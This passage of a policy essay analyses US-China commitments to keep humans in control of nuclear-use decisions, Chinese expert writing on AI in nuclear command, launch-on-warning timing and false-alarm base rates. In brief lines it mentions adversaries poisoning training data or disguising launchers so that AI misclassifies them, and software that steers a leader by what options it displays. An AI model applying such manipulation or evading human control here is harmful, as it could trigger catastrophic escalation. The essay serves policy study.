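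The setting may explain why China agreed in Lima but not in Seoul. In Seoul it would have added its name to a long text that others had promoted, whereas in Lima it negotiated a single sentence as Washington's equal. China may also have agreed because the sentence required it to give up very little. Sullivan saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons over to AI, and called the principle a basic one to build on.

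Beijing resisted the promise for months, which is odd if the promise required so little of it. Chinese officials may have worried about what would come next. Sullivan hoped that the statement would become a foundation for wider work on reducing nuclear risks, and he conceded that further steps were up to Beijing. China keeps its nuclear plans secret, so it could accept the principle and still dislike the talks that might follow. This is an inference, since neither government has given a reason for the resistance.

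### Three ways to join AI to nuclear forces

Chinese specialists have written about what such a conversation would have to cover. Su and Yuan (2023), in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, translated extracts from this literature for the European Leadership Network, a think tank. One of the extracts lists three ways of combining AI with nuclear weapons:

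- AI could analyse intelligence and support decisions. By cross-checking data, it might recognise a nuclear attack faster and predict where an enemy will deploy its weapons.
- AI could improve the systems for command and control. Another extract suggests networks that repair themselves after a cyberattack or jamming.
- Engineers could build more autonomous launchers, which would strengthen the weapons' ability to strike by themselves.

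The Lima statement permits better analysis and better networks. It also permits a truck that drives itself to a hiding place and prepares its missile after Xi has given the order, because the decision remains his, but not a truck that fires on its own. The extract does not distinguish between these two kinds of autonomous launcher.

A related extract calls more autonomous launchers technically achievable but lists doubtful reliability, legal and moral objections, and the military's lack of trust as obstacles. Better engineering could improve reliability and trust. The list does not include a Chinese rule against such launchers, though an author who knew of a secret rule could not have mentioned it.

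These extracts do not describe Chinese plans. The list concerns nuclear weapons in general, and two PLA analysts took a similar list from an article by James Johnson in a Western journal. Another extract states that the major nuclear powers had not yet openly promoted AI in their nuclear combat systems.

Su and Yuan find a general consensus among policy experts, academics and some PLA officers that AI should only assist at the strategic level, and that people should keep the final decision even if the technology advances rapidly. The 2019 PLA Daily article from the Academy of Military Science on AI command systems took the same position. The consensus is unofficial, and Su and Yuan quote examples of opinions instead of counting how many authors hold them. They also note that China's 2021 paper on military AI demanded human control of "relevant weapon systems" without mentioning nuclear ones.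 The Lima statement addressed nuclear weapons a year after their study, but covered only the decision to use them.

The same experts expect AI to make mistakes. One warns that automated early warning makes it hard for people to intervene when an alarm is false. Others fear that an enemy could contaminate the training data or disguise its mobile launchers so that the software misclassifies them. Another argues that people are unlikely to believe an instruction that the system cannot explain. Their doubt would be a useful safeguard, but only if they had time to ask for an explanation.

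Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 review of Chinese writing, distinguishes the final decision from the tasks that support it, which the Lima statement does not do. Armed forces can use AI to process warnings, choose targets and draft responses while a person still makes the final decision. Some Chinese scholars want AI for these tasks. They worry that information about an enemy's actions could overwhelm commanders, and they think AI could give leaders more time by separating false warnings from real ones. They also expect it to generate options for responding to an attack.

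Sceptics in the same literature reply that there is too little good data to train a model. No country has recorded a large nuclear attack, so developers would have to rely on simulations and missile tests. Analysts also worry about deepfakes, such as a forged recording of a foreign leader that reaches an intelligence service during a crisis.

The Jamestown Foundation warns that this kind of analysis has limited predictive power because Beijing reveals little about its nuclear build-up and even less about any plans to add AI. Jingdong Yuan, who co-wrote the 2023 study, reports the same problem in *China and AI-Military Integration* (2026). He still finds little public information about AI in China's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and no detailed Chinese discussion of the country's own work in the area. He concludes that Chinese analysts have fairly low trust in AI and therefore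 insist on human intervention. He also calls Beijing's position ambivalent because it explores military AI but declines to be bound by declarations.

He writes in his paper that nuclear command systems "increasingly rely on expert systems" and deep learning. This is not evidence that the PLA has installed such software. Although the sentence comes soon after a passage on China's nuclear modernisation, it closely matches an extract in the 2023 study that describes the nuclear powers in general.

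### Central command and launch on warning

China's system for controlling its nuclear forces gives it a strong reason to keep a person in charge. The Communist Party does not let its generals decide on nuclear war, so it is unlikely to let a machine decide. The political scientist Fiona Cunningham describes a highly centralised system in which only the top leadership, acting through the Central Military Commission, can order the forces to prepare or fire nuclear weapons. In her account, China also puts great weight on preventing an unauthorised launch.

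Centralisation, however, means that an attack could prevent a launch by killing or cutting off the few people who can order it. One remedy is a communications network that survives the attack, which may be why Chinese authors are interested in networks that repair themselves. Another is to let officers or machines fire under orders given in advance, but that would weaken the control that centralisation is meant to protect. Centralised command is therefore a much stronger reason to automate communications than to automate launch.

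Deciding quickly used to matter less for China than for the United States or Russia. Beijing has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. A country that plans to absorb an attack and then retaliate can take hours or days to decide, if enough of its missiles and leaders survive.

The US Department of Defense thinks this is changing. In a December 2024 report, which the Jamestown Foundation summarises, it assessed that China is building sensors in space and on the ground that would let it launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after detecting an attack but before the first warhead explodes. The assessment comes from China's main rival, and it covers China's ability to launch on warning rather than any decision to rely on it.

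If the assessment is right, China has a new use for AI: helping officers judge within minutes, from radar tracks and satellite data, whether an attack is under way. Officers would not need that help if they waited for explosions before firing. If China launched because of a false alarm, it would break its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, so its ability to keep that promise would depend partly on the quality of its warning software.

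Beijing has more reason to rely on launch on warning if it expects to lose its missiles in a first strike. Chinese experts disagree about how AI affects the missiles' chances of surviving one. The pessimists expect American AI to find mobile launchers and guide precise conventional weapons to them. A PLA Daily article warned that drone swarms could attack missiles, command posts and warning systems.

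The optimists answer that drones carrying conventional explosives cannot destroy hardened silos or reach launchers in mountain caves. They expect enough Chinese weapons to survive a first strike that nobody would gain by launching one. If Xi's advisers believe the optimists, he can safely wait, which protects human judgement better than any statement about AI.

Another danger is that armed forces sometimes run conventional and nuclear missiles through the same command networks, as Yuan explains. An American strike meant to stop conventional missiles in a war over Taiwan could then look like the start of an attack on China's nuclear forces. Software might detect the strike perfectly and still fail to identify its purpose.

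### A missile warning, minute by minute

In this example, which uses invented times, a missile takes 30 minutes to reach China. After the leader gives an order, his forces need eight minutes to authenticate it and launch, so he must decide by minute 22. The table also includes a missile fired from closer range, which takes 20 minutes. In each case, the leader can decide only after he is on the call and has been given options.

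| Minutes after the enemy's launch | 30-minute flight, staff alone | 30-minute flight, with AI | 20-minute flight, staff alone | 20-minute flight, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the missile | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Warning judged real | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Leader on the line | 15 | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Options ready | 19 | 10 | 19 | 10 |
| Last moment to order a launch | 22 | 22 | 12 | 12 |
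| Time left to decide | 3 minutes | 12 minutes | None | 2 minutes |

The Chinese scholars who favour AI are right about the longer flight, because AI gives the leader 12 minutes to decide instead of three. If a second, independent radar needs five minutes to confirm the attack, he can wait for it.

In the case of the shorter flight, a leader without AI cannot launch on warning at all, so he has to wait and see whether anything explodes. With AI, his staff can offer him the choice, but he has only two minutes to decide and cannot wait for the second radar. The software has therefore added a decision that he is likely to make badly. He could still refuse to launch on a warning alone, and making that refusal a policy would protect him from the pressure.

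Software can also narrow a leader's choice through what it displays. Suppose it drafts 40 possible responses and shows the three with the highest scores, all of them launches. The leader picks one, so a person has made the decision, as the Lima statement requires. But he has not considered waiting, because the software did not show that option. The designer who chose how to score the options, perhaps years earlier, influenced the outcome and probably did not think of the scoring as a decision about nuclear war.

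A display of the software's accuracy can also mislead the person reading it. Suppose that a warning system observes 1,000 rocket launches a year, most of them tests and satellite missions, and mistakes one in 10,000 for an attack. It then produces a false alarm about once every ten years. If real attacks come on average once in 1,000 years, there will be about 100 false alarms for each real one. So although the system is right 99.99 per cent of the time, an alarm from it would have only about a 1 per cent chance of being real.

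The calculation changes in a crisis. If the leader has reason to think there is a 1 per cent chance of an attack this week, and the system observes 20 launches in that time, an alarm is about 83 per cent likely to be real. The radar data and the software are the same in both cases, but the prior judgement of how likely the enemy was to attack is different. That judgement depends on politics, recent messages and the other side's motives. The need for it is the strongest practical reason for human control, but only if the person has time to use it.

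It would help if the software also had to present the evidence against its conclusion, as PLA Daily's article on AI sycophancy proposed. A leader with 12 minutes could read a short list of reasons to doubt the warning, but one with two minutes probably could not.

### What Washington, London and Paris have promised

The three Western nuclear powers, the United States, Britain and France, have made a broader promise than the one in Lima. In a joint statement that Yuan quotes, they call for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment".

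The word "informing" means the promise covers the warning and the options given to the leader, and "executing" means it also covers the crews who launch the missiles. If AI alone judged a warning to be real and passed it to the leader, that would probably breach this promise, but not the Lima statement. The wording is still loose, because Britain, France and the United States do not define "critical", and a technician watching the software work might count as "involvement". The three governments made the promise in the same words, so it does not show any difference between their policies.

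In December 2024, Congress wrote a related principle into the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, which makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the checks that an order comes from the command authorities, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The provision states a policy and doesn't set out a detailed procedure. Repealing it would take another act of Congress, whereas either president could abandon the Lima statement without anyone's permission.

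| Stage | Lima statement | American, British and French statement | US statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning and analysis | Not covered | Covered if "critical" to informing the decision | Covered only where AI might compromise safeguards |
| Decision to use nuclear weapons | Covered | Covered | Assumes that the president decides |
| Carrying out the order | Not clearly covered | Covered if "critical" | Covered |

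None of the three texts lets outsiders inspect a country's command system. None sets a minimum time for a decision either, so all three allow the two-minute choice in the example.

China's narrower promise does not prove that it plans to automate warning more than the others. Washington also wants AI in parts of its nuclear system, and Chinese analysts see those plans as a threat to China's ability to retaliate. Beijing may prefer not to limit itself in an area where it thinks it is behind. According to Yuan, China has promoted agreements that would ban AI-enabled attacks on other countries' strategic forces. Such a ban would protect Chinese missiles without restricting Chinese warning software.

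The five recognised nuclear powers, which also include Russia, have no joint statement on the subject. Yuan recommends that they extend the existing promises to all five, and that governments work towards a binding ban on AI in NC3 playing "any role in making nuclear use decisions". Taken literally, that would forbid software that helps identify a missile, since its output affects the decision. Beijing would be unlikely to accept such a ban if it wants the warning systems Washington thinks it is building, and governments could not easily verify each other's compliance. A rule that two independent sensors must agree before anyone presents a launch option would be narrower and easier to defend.

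### Since Lima

Sullivan admitted in Lima that he had no assurance that the next administration would continue the agreement. Two years later, it is unclear whether Xi and President Trump have reaffirmed it, and neither government has published further details.

In the passage Yuan quotes, China's November 2025 arms-control white paper restated the general principle that people take "the ultimate responsibility" and all relevant weapons systems are under human control. This presumably covers nuclear missiles, but the passage repeats the broad wording of 2021 instead of building on the specific wording of 2024. UN members also adopted a resolution in November 2025 on the possible risks of AI in nuclear command systems. When Yuan reviewed the subject in May 2026, the US-China agreement he cited was still the Lima statement.

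According to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi used that phrase when he met Trump in September 2026, but he was referring to AI in general. The same visit produced the new AI dialogue and the channel for reporting incidents.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both governments' accounts. For the American side, Scott Bessent said that people are always "involved" in military decisions and that AI is not autonomous "for major military actions". China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control.

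As in Lima, the American account contained a commitment on military AI that the Chinese one lacked. A nuclear strike is certainly a major military action, so Bessent's version would cover it. But "involved" is weaker than "control", and his words, as Rediff quotes them, do not mention nuclear weapons. The agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

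Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands. He also complained that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. American and Chinese officials could work through a false missile warning together without revealing where their launchers are or how their sensors perform. They would have to discuss how many minutes a leader needs and what he should see on the screen.
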